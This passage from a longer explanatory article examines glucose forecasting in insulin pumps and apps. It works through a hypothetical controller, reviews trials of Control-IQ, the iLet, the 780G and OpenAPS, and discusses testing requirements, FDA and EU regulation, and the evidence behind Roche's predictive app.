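Suppose someone with a steady glucose of 120 mg/dL eats the 60 g meal from earlier examples, doesn't enter it in the pump and takes no bolus. Without extra insulin, the meal would eventually raise glucose by 144 mg/dL, to 264. Each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, so a bolus of 144 / 30 = 4.8 units would offset the rise exactly. Insulin reaches the blood with the same 55-minute time constant as before and, for simplicity, acts on arrival.

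An invented controller takes a reading every 15 minutes and applies two rules:

Forecast for one hour later = latest reading + 2 × (change over the last 15 minutes)

Extra insulin = (forecast − 120) / 30 − insulin on board

The system never adds more than 0.5 units at a time. If the result is negative, it withholds basal insulin. The basal rate is 0.8 units an hour, so it can withhold at most 0.2 units every 15 minutes. Insulin on board here means only the extra insulin, minus any basal insulin withheld. Glucose values and errors are in mg/dL.

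| Minutes after eating | Sensor reading | Forecast for one hour later | Reading one hour later | Error | Extra insulin so far (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 168 | −48 | 0 |
| 30 | 134 | 156 | 195 | −39 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 168 | 202 | 206 | −4 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 195 | 218 | 204 | +14 | 2.8 |
| 120 | 206 | 214 | 193 | +21 | 3.8 |
| 150 | 204 | 199 | 180 | +19 | 4.2 |
| 180 | 193 | 181 | 167 | +14 | 4.3 |

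The early forecasts are far too low, so the controller gives too little insulin at first, then more as the readings rise. The sensor reading peaks at 207 mg/dL after two and a quarter hours and falls back to 180 after three and a half hours. By four hours the controller has given 4.4 units, enough to bring glucose down to about 132 without causing hypoglycemia.

The later forecasts are too high because the trend rule does not account for insulin that has yet to act. Subtracting this insulin on board prevents an overdose. Without that step, the controller would have given 5.8 units by three hours, more than the whole meal required, and would still be adding more.

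Raising the maximum dose from 0.5 to 1 unit lowers peak glucose only from 207 to 196 mg/dL. The peak is mostly due to delays in sensing the meal and absorbing the insulin.

### One large bolus

If the forecast is right, a person who announces the same meal and takes all 4.8 units at the first bite does much better than the controller, with glucose peaking at about 145 mg/dL. But the whole dose depends on that one forecast. If the food never comes, glucose falls below 70 mg/dL in about 70 minutes and reaches 40 after two hours, even if the pump stops basal insulin 15 minutes after the bolus.

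The controller can make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the controller's forecasts far too high for an hour while the user isn't eating. The controller gives the maximum dose four times, for a total of 2 units.

| Situation | Extra insulin | Result for blood glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Meal eaten, one bolus at the start | 4.8 units | Peak of 145 mg/dL |
| Meal eaten but unannounced, controller only | 4.4 units over four hours | Peak of 208 mg/dL |
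| One bolus, no meal | 4.8 units | 40 mg/dL after two hours |
| Forecasts too high for an hour, no meal | 2 units, then basal withheld | Lowest level of 89 mg/dL |

In the last case, the controller recovers by withholding basal insulin as soon as the readings are correct again. If it had continued normal basal delivery, glucose would have settled at 60 mg/dL.

### Why a forecast that is too high is harder to correct

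When a forecast is too low, the controller gives too little insulin but can supply the rest later. At its maximum rate, the hypothetical controller makes up a 2-unit shortfall in an hour. Too much insulin, which results from a forecast that is too high, is harder to correct because the controller can only withhold basal insulin. At 0.8 units an hour, it takes two and a half hours to offset 2 units and would take six to offset a mistaken 4.8-unit bolus. Most of the excess insulin would have acted by then, so the person would need to eat to counter it.

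Low glucose is also a more urgent danger than high glucose, so it makes sense for a controller to give less insulin than its forecast implies. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Control-IQ, the commercial system described earlier, gives only 60% of the correction it calculates, and at most one automatic correction an hour.

The 60% rule reduces the risk of hypoglycemia when a forecast is too high. If the forecast is 210 mg/dL and the target is 120, a full correction is 3 units. If glucose was actually heading for 160, those 3 units would bring it down to 70, the threshold for hypoglycemia. With 60% of the dose, or 1.8 units, it would end at 106. When the forecast is right, the smaller dose leaves glucose at 156 until the next correction.

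Limits can also hold back insulin that someone needs. In the main trial of the iLet, another commercial system, two children had long periods of high glucose even though the pump was giving the most insulin its algorithm allowed. Doctors prescribed them long-acting insulin to use alongside the pump. Similarly, Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that clinicians find raising the maximum basal rate on a system called twiist lets it correct high glucose quickly, even in people who rarely bolus.

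### What commercial systems forecast

According to *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, approved systems adjust insulin every 5 to 10 minutes and are usually based on model predictive control, proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control or fuzzy logic.

A model predictive controller forecasts glucose under different insulin plans, picks the best plan and carries out only its first few minutes. It repeats this process when the next reading arrives. Lo Presti and colleagues place Control-IQ in this group and describe it as predicting up to half an hour ahead. That is long enough to detect an approaching low, but insulin acts too slowly for such a short forecast to show whether a dose was the right size. The system has to size doses using other rules, such as how far one unit usually lowers that person's glucose.

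CamAPS FX, a phone app that controls an insulin pump, also uses model predictive control. The app resets the insulin rate every 8 to 12 minutes and updates its estimates of how strongly and how long insulin acts in each user (Thabit, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*).

The MiniMed 780G uses PID control, which needs no explicit forecast. In simplified form, the rule is

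Insulin = P × (glucose − target) + I × (sum of past differences from target) + D × (rate of change)

P, I and D are fixed weights. The D term responds to how fast glucose is changing, so it acts partly as a forecast. If D is 20 times P and glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute, the D term adds as much insulin as if glucose were already 40 mg/dL higher, which is equivalent to assuming the rise will continue for 20 minutes. Once basal delivery has reached its limit, the 780G can give a correction bolus every five minutes.

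Many commercial algorithms are trade secrets (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026, *Fully closed-loop systems*), so the exact forecasts inside other products are hard to compare.

### The main trials of Control-IQ and the iLet

In the trial that established Control-IQ, Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without automation, in a two-to-one ratio, and followed them for 26 weeks. Several forecasting studies in earlier sections used the DCLP3 data from this trial.

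Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. People using Control-IQ also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. Nobody in either group had a severe low, and one person using Control-IQ had ketoacidosis. The advantage in time in range was larger at night (76% vs. 59%) than by day (70% vs. 59%). Brown and colleagues attribute this pattern to the algorithm, which aims for lower glucose in the second half of the night, although it could also arise because few people eat at night.

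The most serious fault during the trial was a software error, unrelated to forecasting, that could stop insulin for several hours or trigger a mistaken bolus when delivery restarted. The researchers switched off automatic control for 33 participants, for a median of two weeks, until they had a corrected version. The error caused no serious harm.

Later trials support the main result. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 analysis of seven randomized trials, found a gain in time in range of 11.75 percentage points but no clear reduction in daytime lows.

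The iLet needs less input from its user, who enters only body weight at setup and describes each meal as "usual", "more" or "less" instead of counting carbohydrate. The pump gives about 75% of its estimated meal dose at once, and the user cannot change the amount. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the iLet with standard care in 326 people aged 6 to 79 over 13 weeks. About 30% of the standard-care group already used another automated system.

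| Measure | iLet | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| HbA1c after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Time in range | 65% | 54% |
| Severe lows | 10 | 3 |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

The HbA1c blood test reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. The difference in severe lows may be due to chance (P = 0.39), but 13 weeks and 13 events are too few to rule out a real increase. The iLet group had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, nearly all from failed infusion sets. The standard-care group had two, but the researchers did not ask that group to report such failures.

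Both trials are strong evidence that feedback lets insulin delivery systems cope with everyday forecast errors. Neither trial isolated the effect of people no longer announcing meals. iLet users announced an average of three meals a day.

### Breakfasts without a bolus

Lo Presti and colleagues tested unannounced meals in 20 people aged 11 to 18, ten using Control-IQ and ten using the 780G. At home, each participant ate two different breakfasts, bread with jam and bread with cured beef. They ate each breakfast three times after announcing it and taking a bolus, and three times without doing either. The researchers randomized the order of the two conditions and left a week between them. Participants started a test meal only if their glucose was between 80 and 150 mg/dL.

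| Measure | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after two hours | 30.9 mg/dL | 71.5 mg/dL |
| Difference from the start after four hours | 1.8 mg/dL | 5.0 mg/dL |
| Peak glucose | 182 mg/dL | 226 mg/dL |
| Time in range over four hours | 82.9% | 66.8% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The study's abstract gets the two-hour result backwards, but the full results clearly show that glucose rose much more after unannounced meals. The pumps brought it back near its starting level within four hours. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for about six minutes after announced meals, compared with one minute after unannounced meals. This fits the worked example, in which a missed meal causes high glucose and insulin given in advance causes low glucose.

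After unannounced meals, glucose rose by 56 mg/dL in two hours with the 780G and by 87 mg/dL with Control-IQ. This doesn't prove that PID control is better than forecasting. The participants used their own pumps, so the researchers could not randomize the device, and the two groups wore different sensors. The 780G can also correct every five minutes, while Control-IQ can correct only once an hour, and this difference alone could explain the result.

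The breakfasts were also small. Each contained about 30 g of carbohydrate, half as much as the meal in the worked example, and little fat. Many lunches and dinners are two or three times that size.

In a research clinic, Thabit and colleagues gave adults using CamAPS FX a larger meal (60 g) with no bolus, once with standard insulin and once with a faster-acting type. Among the 17 people analyzed, glucose was in range for only 19% of the next four hours with standard insulin and 23% with the faster type, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With standard insulin, glucose was above 250 mg/dL for 45% of that time. There were almost no lows with either type.

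The invented controller kept glucose in range for a little over 40% of the same period, so the worked example is too optimistic. Real insulin takes longer to act, and these participants arrived at the clinic with glucose near 160 mg/dL, not 120.

### Weeks without announcing meals

Results averaged over whole days look better, because they include nights and the hours between meals. Some of the longest experience comes from OpenAPS, a family of open-source algorithms started by people with diabetes and their relatives. When glucose rises unexpectedly, the software gives a series of small boluses and offsets them by reducing basal delivery, so that the insulin acts sooner. Lal and colleagues stress that it must also cut insulin quickly once glucose stops rising.

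In CLOSE-IT, a randomized trial of this software, adults with type 1 diabetes announced meals for 12 weeks, then half stopped and half continued for another 12 weeks. Time in range at the end was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 higher. The results are preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. In a smaller study, 16 adolescents at a camp tried three ways of handling meals for three days each. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% whether they counted carbohydrate, gave a rough meal size or announced nothing.

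Commercial developers are now testing the same idea. Bellini reports the first human trial of MiniMed Vivera, a new algorithm. Twenty-four adults used it for three consecutive three-week periods. Time in range was 82.3% when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they could choose whether to announce. Skipping all announcements reduced time in range by about two hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2 to 0.3%, or three to four minutes a day.

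The participants had well-controlled diabetes, with an average HbA1c of 6.9% at the start, and had already spent about 83% of their time in range on the 780G. People with higher or more variable glucose may lose more by skipping announcements. In late October, Isaacs (2026) still described AID systems in *Diabetes Dialogue* as relying on users to announce meals and exercise.

These trials counter much of the original argument. When the forecast misses a meal, the pump gives too little insulin and makes up the shortfall gradually, which leaves people with high glucose for hours but has not caused many lows.

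### Why the record doesn't cover a learned forecaster

None of this shows that a pump would be safe with a new machine-learning forecaster. In most of the systems with trial evidence, the designers built in the rule that more insulin lowers glucose instead of leaving the system to learn it from data. These systems may adjust a few numbers for each user, such as how strongly insulin acts, but a PID controller, for example, cannot wrongly learn that more insulin raises glucose.

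Feedback depends on the model getting that direction right. If forecasts are always 20 mg/dL too high but otherwise sound, the invented controller settles at 100 mg/dL instead of 120, which is tolerable. But some accurate models, as the previous section described, have learned to predict that insulin raises glucose. A controller that used such a model to pick doses would withhold insulin at 200 mg/dL. Five minutes later glucose would be higher, and the controller would withhold insulin again. If glucose were falling toward 60, it would give more insulin.

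A manufacturer could keep existing dose limits and suspension rules when adding a learned forecaster, which would reduce the harm from any one wrong forecast. These safeguards protect less well against repeated errors. Under the hypothetical controller's 0.5-unit limit, an error repeated for an hour still adds up to 2 units, enough to lower glucose by 60 mg/dL.

Programs that detect meals and dose for them have performed better in simulation than in clinical tests. In 2018, Ramkissoon and colleagues cited two such systems that kept simulated adults' glucose in range about 90% of the time after meals. They noted that in clinical tests, systems of this kind still missed most of the high glucose after meals and caused many lows. As a precaution, they switched their own detector off between 11 pm and 6 am.

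The newer studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. In one simulation, a detector that found most meals with few false alarms led to more time in range than announcing meals did. In another, detection took 40 minutes, and time in range was lower than with announcing meals.

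## The evidence needed before a forecast informs insulin decisions

The evidence a forecast needs depends on what a person or pump will do with it, because a forecast that is safe to display may not be safe to use for dosing. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each of the four uses described at the start, though no regulator follows exactly this scheme.

| Use | Main danger | Evidence needed before release |
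|---|---|---|
| Display | False reassurance, or people dosing from the forecast | Accuracy in held-out patients, split by meals and lows; silent running on live data; a test of how users read the screen |
| Alarm | Missed lows and alarm fatigue | The tests for a display, plus a prospective study of recall, notice and false alarms |
| Dose advice that a person confirms | A model that has insulin's effect wrong, and a person who accepts its advice | The tests for an alarm, plus simulated dose changes and a randomized trial |
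| Automatic dosing | Repeated wrong doses that nobody checks | The tests for dose advice, run on the complete system, including sensor faults and lost connections |

All four also need monitoring after release.

### What each test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients | Accuracy for people the model has never seen | Accuracy for kinds of people missing from the data |
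| Results split by meals and lows | Whether a good average hides large errors | Errors after meals that nobody recorded |
| Simulated dose changes | Whether the model predicts insulin's effect correctly in a simulator | Whether it does so in real people |
| Silent running | Accuracy with real delays, gaps and sensor faults | How people would respond to the forecasts |
| Prospective study | What people do with the forecasts | Whether they would have done as well without them |
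| Randomized trial | The average effect on outcomes such as time in range | Very rare harm, or effects in people the trial excluded |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harm and gradual loss of accuracy | Harm that nobody reports |

In silent running, the software makes forecasts from live data and stores them without showing them to anyone. This exposes problems that a cleaned-up dataset can hide, such as late readings and missing insulin records. Developers of a dose adviser can also compare its suggestions with the doses people took. Suppose the software would have suggested 6 units, but the person took 4 and their glucose ended at 90 mg/dL. If each unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, the suggested dose would have brought it down to 30 mg/dL. That would be a serious warning, but it relies on an assumed effect of insulin because the person didn't take the suggested dose.

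In a simulator, researchers can give the same simulated patient two different doses and compare the results. Namazi and Shakeri present their tests of simulated dose changes as a step before prospective or closed-loop validation. A model that fails such a test should not go into a dosing trial, but passing shows only that its predictions match the simulator's results.

A randomized trial compares similar people with and without the forecast. It need not be huge. If time in range varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 175 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The trial should test the finished product, because the most serious fault in Control-IQ's main trial was a software error unrelated to forecasting.

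### How much testing rare harm requires

A few weeks of data may be enough to estimate average accuracy, but ruling out rare harm takes far longer. Suppose researchers test a dose adviser at 300 meals and find no harmful error. If the true chance of one is p per meal, the chance of seeing none in n meals is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

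For 300 meals, the limit is about 1%. At three meals a day, that would be one harmful error every 33 days for each user.

| Rate to rule out, per person | Meals needed with no harmful error | Total testing time |
|---|---|---|
| One every 33 days | 300 | 100 days |
| One a year | 3,300 | 3 years |
| One every 10 years | 33,000 | 30 years |
| One every 100 years | 330,000 | 300 years |

Together, 300 people could complete the testing time in the last row in a year. If one harmful error occurred during that testing, reaching the same limit would take 58% more meals. Researchers should also count dangerous advice that the person rejected, because the next person may accept it.

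Severe lows are harder to study because they also happen without the software. In the iLet trial, people on standard care had 10.8 severe lows per 100 person-years. A trial would need about 730 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in that rate. The iLet trial covered only about 80 person-years in total.

The formula also assumes that meals are independent tests, but one person's meals are affected by the same habits, settings and sometimes the same faulty sensor. A common correction divides the number of meals by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of meals per person and ρ is the correlation between outcomes at two of one person's meals. If the 300 meals came from 10 people and ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 3.9. The test would provide only as much information as 77 independent meals, and the upper limit would rise to almost 4%, or one harmful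 error every nine days.

Testing more meals from the same few people does not make up for having too few people. If the adviser fails for anyone whose stomach empties unusually slowly, and one user in ten has this trait, a test with 10 people has a 35% chance of including none of them, however many meals each person eats. By the same formula, if a test finds no problem in 10 people, a problem could still affect up to 26% of users, at 95% confidence.

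### US and EU rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies different rules to displays, sensors and dosing software. A secondary display that repeats CGM readings must carry the warning "Dosing decisions should not be made based on this device", according to the rule text in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1350*. Software for reviewing past CGM data has its own category, and eCFR's *§ 862.2120 Continuous glucose monitor data management system* specifies that such software does not calculate doses or recommend treatment.

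FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical limits for sensors that supply readings to dosing systems. The manufacturer must compare sensor readings with laboratory blood measurements taken at the same time. The table shows the main limits for adults.

| Sensor reading | Share that must be close | Limit on large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
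| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval must exceed each percentage, so a small study with good results may still fail. Even with no large errors, a company would need 299 independent readings to pass a 99% limit, by the same calculation as for the 300 meals. The study must also have no sensor readings below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70.

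The rule groups results by sensor reading, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma described earlier. But if a sensor shows 75 mg/dL when blood glucose is 55, the rule counts this as one moderate error in the large middle group, where it barely changes the group's overall accuracy. The rule therefore also requires the label to report accuracy by blood glucose range and the rate of missed alerts.

These limits apply to measurements, not forecasts. A sensor could meet all of them while an app that uses its readings makes two-hour forecasts that are off by 100 mg/dL.

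Software that sets insulin doses automatically comes under FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Under this rule, the company must supply clinical data from the intended users in realistic situations and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely. The rule sets no numerical limit on forecast error. FDA can also require data collection after release to look for rare harm. The label must warn against use in children unless evidence shows that the device is safe for them. In February 2026, FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared Medtronic's predictive low-glucose software under this rule, although the software has no user interface of its own.

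Dose advice for a person to confirm falls between these categories. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* covers software that helps health professionals adjust insulin pump therapy. The software's label must list the compatible insulins, the data the software needs, the recommendations it gives and its limitations. Innolitics lists insulin dose calculators that use CGM data as a separate category.

FDA's broader guidance on AI devices was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the 67-page draft from January 2025, which covers a product's whole life, from development to use. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* summarizes FDA's expectations as testing in representative populations, dealing with bias early and watching for loss of accuracy after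 release.

The EU has no equivalent list of numerical limits for sensors. Its Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa, or in class IIb if those decisions could seriously damage health, or class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Closed-loop systems are also in class III. An independent organization called a notified body must assess products in all three classes. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in medical devices, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but these do not yet apply.

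### A forecast already on sale

Roche's Accu-Chek SmartGuide Predict is a phone app that adds forecasts to the company's glucose sensor. It has the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU. The table summarizes the advice in Accu-Chek's public FAQ, which is separate from the formal instructions for use.

| Forecast | Horizon | Advice to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Low glucose warning | 30 minutes | Eat or drink 15 g of carbohydrate and check again after 15 minutes |
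| Glucose forecast, if it shows a high within 30 minutes | 2 hours | Consider exercise or an insulin correction, but wait if a recent bolus is still acting |
| Glucose forecast, if it shows a high after 31 to 120 minutes | 2 hours | Do not act yet, and check the forecast again in 30 minutes |
| Night low forecast, if the risk is above 30% | 7 hours | Eat a snack with complex carbohydrate, or prepare to treat a low |

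The FAQ also tells users to discuss all treatment decisions with their diabetes care team. The two-hour forecast appears with error bars. It works without food or insulin entries, though MedTech Dive reports that it is more accurate with them. According to Accu-Chek, the forecast does not account for unlogged insulin or carbohydrate, exercise or alcohol.

The 30-minute cutoff makes sense for accuracy because shorter forecasts have smaller errors. But a 30-minute forecast is too short to show whether a correction dose is the right size, so the user still has to calculate the dose in the usual way.

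*Enhancing the Capabilities of Continuous Glucose Monitoring With a Predictive App* (Herrero, Andorrà and colleagues, 2024) is the main published test of the app's accuracy. It covered forecasts 30 minutes to two hours ahead in three datasets, with 21, 59 and 226 people. These groups are a reasonable size for measuring average accuracy but small for finding a problem that affects only some people. Even if nobody in the smallest group had such a problem, up to 13% of similar users might. The equivalent figure for the largest group is 1.3%.

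A high score can still leave many errors. *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia* (2020) evaluated 6.9 million one-hour predictions and found 97.49% of them clinically acceptable. At one forecast every five minutes, the other 2.51% would amount to about seven unacceptable forecasts a day.

### What 204 digital twins can establish

In 2026, Herrero and colleagues used simulation to estimate how much Roche's forecasts could help. The study, summarized in Roche's *Glucose predictions can improve glycemic control* (2026), used 204 digital twins of adults with type 1 diabetes and 29,929 days of data from an earlier trial. Each twin is a simulated copy of a person, fitted to that person's own glucose, insulin and carbohydrate records. In the control group, simulated users treated high and low glucose according to standard guidelines. In the other group, they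 also responded to the app's forecasts, with probabilities the researchers chose.

Roche's summary does not name a funder, but the company makes the app and had a large part in the study. Eight of the study's first ten authors also worked on the 2024 accuracy paper, which came from Roche and IBM. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Improving Glycemic Control in Diabetes* (Jacobs, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2023) lists Roche Diabetes Care as the employer of Pau Herrero, one of the 2026 authors. It lists another, Marc Breton, at the University of Virginia, which developed the simulator.

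The researchers tried three amounts of fast-acting carbohydrate as the response to a low warning.

| Response to a low warning | Time below 70 mg/dL | Average glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts (control) | 4.0% | 151.6 |
| 5 g of carbohydrate | 2.1% | 149.1 |
| 10 g | 1.1% | 153.4 |
| 15 g | 0.8% | 159.6 |

With 10 g of carbohydrate, time below 70 mg/dL fell from about 58 to 16 minutes a day. Time in range rose by 3.6 percentage points, or 52 minutes a day, and low-glucose alarms fell by 67%. Roche calls 10 g the best balance and bases its main results on it, but the FAQ tells users to take 15 g, so the main results do not apply to users who follow the FAQ. In the simulation, 15 g raised average glucose by 8 mg/dL.

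An earlier conference abstract with 20 twins, *Evaluating Glycemic Benefits of an AI-driven Glucose Prediction App*, reported the effects of the three forecasts separately. When the two-hour forecast exceeded 220 mg/dL, simulated users added a correction bolus or took one earlier. Time above 180 mg/dL fell from 25.3% to 22.0%, while time below 70 mg/dL rose from 4.2% to 4.4%. If those boluses responded to highs predicted more than 30 minutes ahead, part of the benefit came from doses that the FAQ advises against. The same may be true of the 2026 study if it kept this rule.

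In the earlier version of the simulation, the control group followed the same rule for high glucose but used current readings instead of forecasts, so the difference came from the forecasts and not from extra treatment. Simulation also lets researchers compare carbohydrate amounts over thousands of days without risk to anyone.

The benefit depends on the simulated users behaving like real ones. Real users may miss a warning, distrust it after several false ones, or eat 40 g of carbohydrate instead of 10. The study's p-values (below 0.001) show that the difference between the simulated groups was unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not test whether the assumptions about behavior were right. A simulator also cannot produce kinds of harm that its designers did not include.

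Neural-network digital twins also need testing before anyone uses them to simulate changes in insulin or carbohydrate, and *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) proposes safety checks for this.

### Real nights with and without a forecast

Roche has also studied real users in *Control of nocturnal hypoglycemia by CGM-based AI-enabled nocturnal hypoglycemia prediction* (2026), which uses records from 249 people with type 1, type 2 or other types of diabetes. It compares nights when a person received the night low forecast with nights when they did not. Everyone included had experienced at least one night-time low and had used the forecast at least once.

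The odds of a low were 20% lower on nights with a forecast (95% interval: 5% to 34%), and the odds of a reading below 54 mg/dL were 31% lower. If lows occurred on 20% of nights without the forecast, 20% lower odds would reduce that to 16.7%, or about one fewer night with a low each month.

The study could not show that the forecast caused the difference. People may check the forecast on evenings when they are paying more attention to their diabetes, and the extra attention could prevent lows by itself. They may also start using it after a run of bad nights, when some improvement was likely anyway. But if people check mainly when they expect trouble, the study could understate any benefit of the forecast.

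Roche assumes that users prevented lows by acting on bedtime warnings, but the study did not record what they did. High glucose was no more common on nights with a forecast than on nights without one. That is reassuring but slightly puzzling, because in the earlier simulation a 30 g bedtime snack after a high-risk forecast raised the share of the night spent above 180 mg/dL from 18.1% to 20.7%. Real users may have eaten smaller snacks, or many may not have eaten at all, in which case something else reduced the lows.

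### Do advisory tools need patient trials?

Guy Bogaarts, a Roche researcher and an author of the night-time study, says on Roche's website that the evidence "proves that targeted AI enabled guidance provides real utility". There is a reasonable case for releasing advisory tools without a randomized trial. Users can ignore the advice, and an unnecessary snack does little harm. Developers may replace a model before a long trial of it ends. Records from ordinary users also include people who would never join a trial, and show how people choose to use the app in daily life.

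The digital-twin researchers were more cautious and called for a real-world clinical trial to confirm the simulated benefits, according to The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care*. Neale Cohen, a diabetes specialist in Melbourne, told the publication that the two kinds of study "answer different questions" and that prospective research remains important.

Marketing can omit that caution. *Roche Is Transforming Diabetes Management with AI*, a Porsche Consulting interview about the app, presents the simulated gains as a "tangible everyday benefit" for patients. Accu-Chek's UK product page cites the digital-twin study as its first reference.

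The simulation had to assume how people respond to a forecast, and the retrospective night-time study did not observe how they respond. Even together, the two studies are weak evidence that responding to a forecast works.

A trial of the forecast for overnight lows would also be practical. The app could calculate the risk every evening but show it only on randomly chosen nights, with the ordinary low alarm always on. If lows occurred on 20% of nights without the forecast and 16.7% with it, a trial of about 4,200 nights in total, or 140 people for a month, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The retrospective study covered 8,158 nights, according to The Medical Republic.

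*A digital twin-enhanced decision support system* (Builes-Montaño, Lema-Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of STUDIA, a more ambitious adviser, in which people who used the system spent more time in range. Participants knew which treatment they had, so extra motivation may explain part of the improvement. In a six-month study of another digital-twin tool, which helps people adjust an automated pump, time in range rose from 72% to 77%, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA’s artificial pancreas uses ‘digital twin’ tech to improve diabetes control*. Neither result applies to Roche's app, but both show that developers can test such tools in patients.

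The evidence needed depends on what the tool recommends. For a display or a suggestion to eat a small snack, good accuracy tests and a period of running the tool without showing users its output are probably enough for release, though not for a claim that the tool improves health. Insulin advice needs a randomized trial. By the figures used earlier, an unnecessary 15 g snack raises glucose by 36 mg/dL, while an unnecessary 2 units of insulin lower it by 60 mg/dL and can't be removed once delivered.

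### When users treat a forecast as dosing advice

A company may intend a forecast only as information, but a forecast of 240 mg/dL looks like a reason to take insulin. For example, someone might inject 4.8 units for a lunch with 60 g of carbohydrate and log the food but forget to log the insulin. Their glucose would rise for a while and then return to 120 mg/dL, but the app has no record of the injection, so it would forecast a large, lasting rise. If they responded by taking 2 more units, their glucose would end up near 60 mg/dL.

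This mistake is most likely among people who inject with ordinary pens, because they have to log each dose by hand. An app could reduce the risk by asking people who log a meal without a dose whether they have taken insulin.

A written instruction not to act on highs forecast for later helps only if people remember it. Developers can test this by showing users a range of forecasts and asking what they would do. If none of 60 users chose to dose from a 90-minute forecast, as many as 5% of all users could still do so, or 5,000 people in a user base of 100,000. People may also act differently at home, when they are worried about high glucose, than they say they would in a test.

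### People missing from the data

Results from one group of patients may not apply to another. Jacobs and colleagues note that most people on intensive insulin therapy still inject their insulin, yet MetaboNet-Bench excludes them. They add that participants in clinical studies usually follow strict rules about food and exercise, which makes their records tidier than those of most users.

Type 2 diabetes accounts for 90.9% of US cases, but most forecasting research has concerned type 1, according to *Effects of a Novel Blood Glucose Forecasting Feature on Glycemic Management*, a 2022 study. Many people with type 2 take no insulin and have steadier glucose, so they need forecasts less. Forecasts need to be tested separately in those who do take insulin, because their bodies may still make some insulin and respond less to each unit.

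Forecast errors are larger in children than in adults, and Roche offers its system only to people aged 18 or over. Forecasting is also difficult during pregnancy because insulin resistance can increase over the months, so a model fitted early on may later overestimate the effect of each dose.

Developers should report the number of people in each group as well as the average error. If a group has only five people and none of them has a problem, up to 45% of similar users could still have one, so the group is practically untested.

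### Monitoring and model updates

Glucose forecasts are easier to monitor than most medical predictions, because a sensor reading shows within hours how wrong each one was. Ten thousand users supply more than 800 person-years of data every month, about ten times as much as the whole iLet trial. With that much data, a company can track bias, rare large errors and false alarms for each group of users, and may notice a gradual loss of accuracy, for example after many users start a drug that slows stomach emptying.

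Sensor data do not show whether a low left someone confused or in need of help, so companies also depend on users and doctors to report harm. A forecast also looks wrong when someone acts on it and prevents the low, so a model could seem to become less accurate after release.

Evidence for one version of a forecaster may not apply to the next. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can submit a plan describing future changes and the tests they must pass, which FDA reviews together with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the company can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, while some other changes still require one. A plan might cover retraining a forecaster on more data, but probably not turning a display into a dose adviser,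 because that changes what the product is for.

The tests in such a plan should measure more than average error. A retrained model can have a lower RMSE but make more large errors, or it can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. Developers therefore need to repeat the simulated dose changes for each new version of a dose adviser. A fixed test set makes versions comparable, and Jeffries and colleagues expect the MetaboNet training data to grow while the test set stays the same. But developers who check many versions against one test set may pick a model that performs well on it by chance, so they also need fresh data from time to time.

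A company can also release an update to a small group first. If 1,000 people used the new version for 30 days without a harmful error, the upper limit on the error rate would be about one per person every 27 years, before any correction for clustering. The next update that changes how the model responds to insulin would need a new count of harmful errors.
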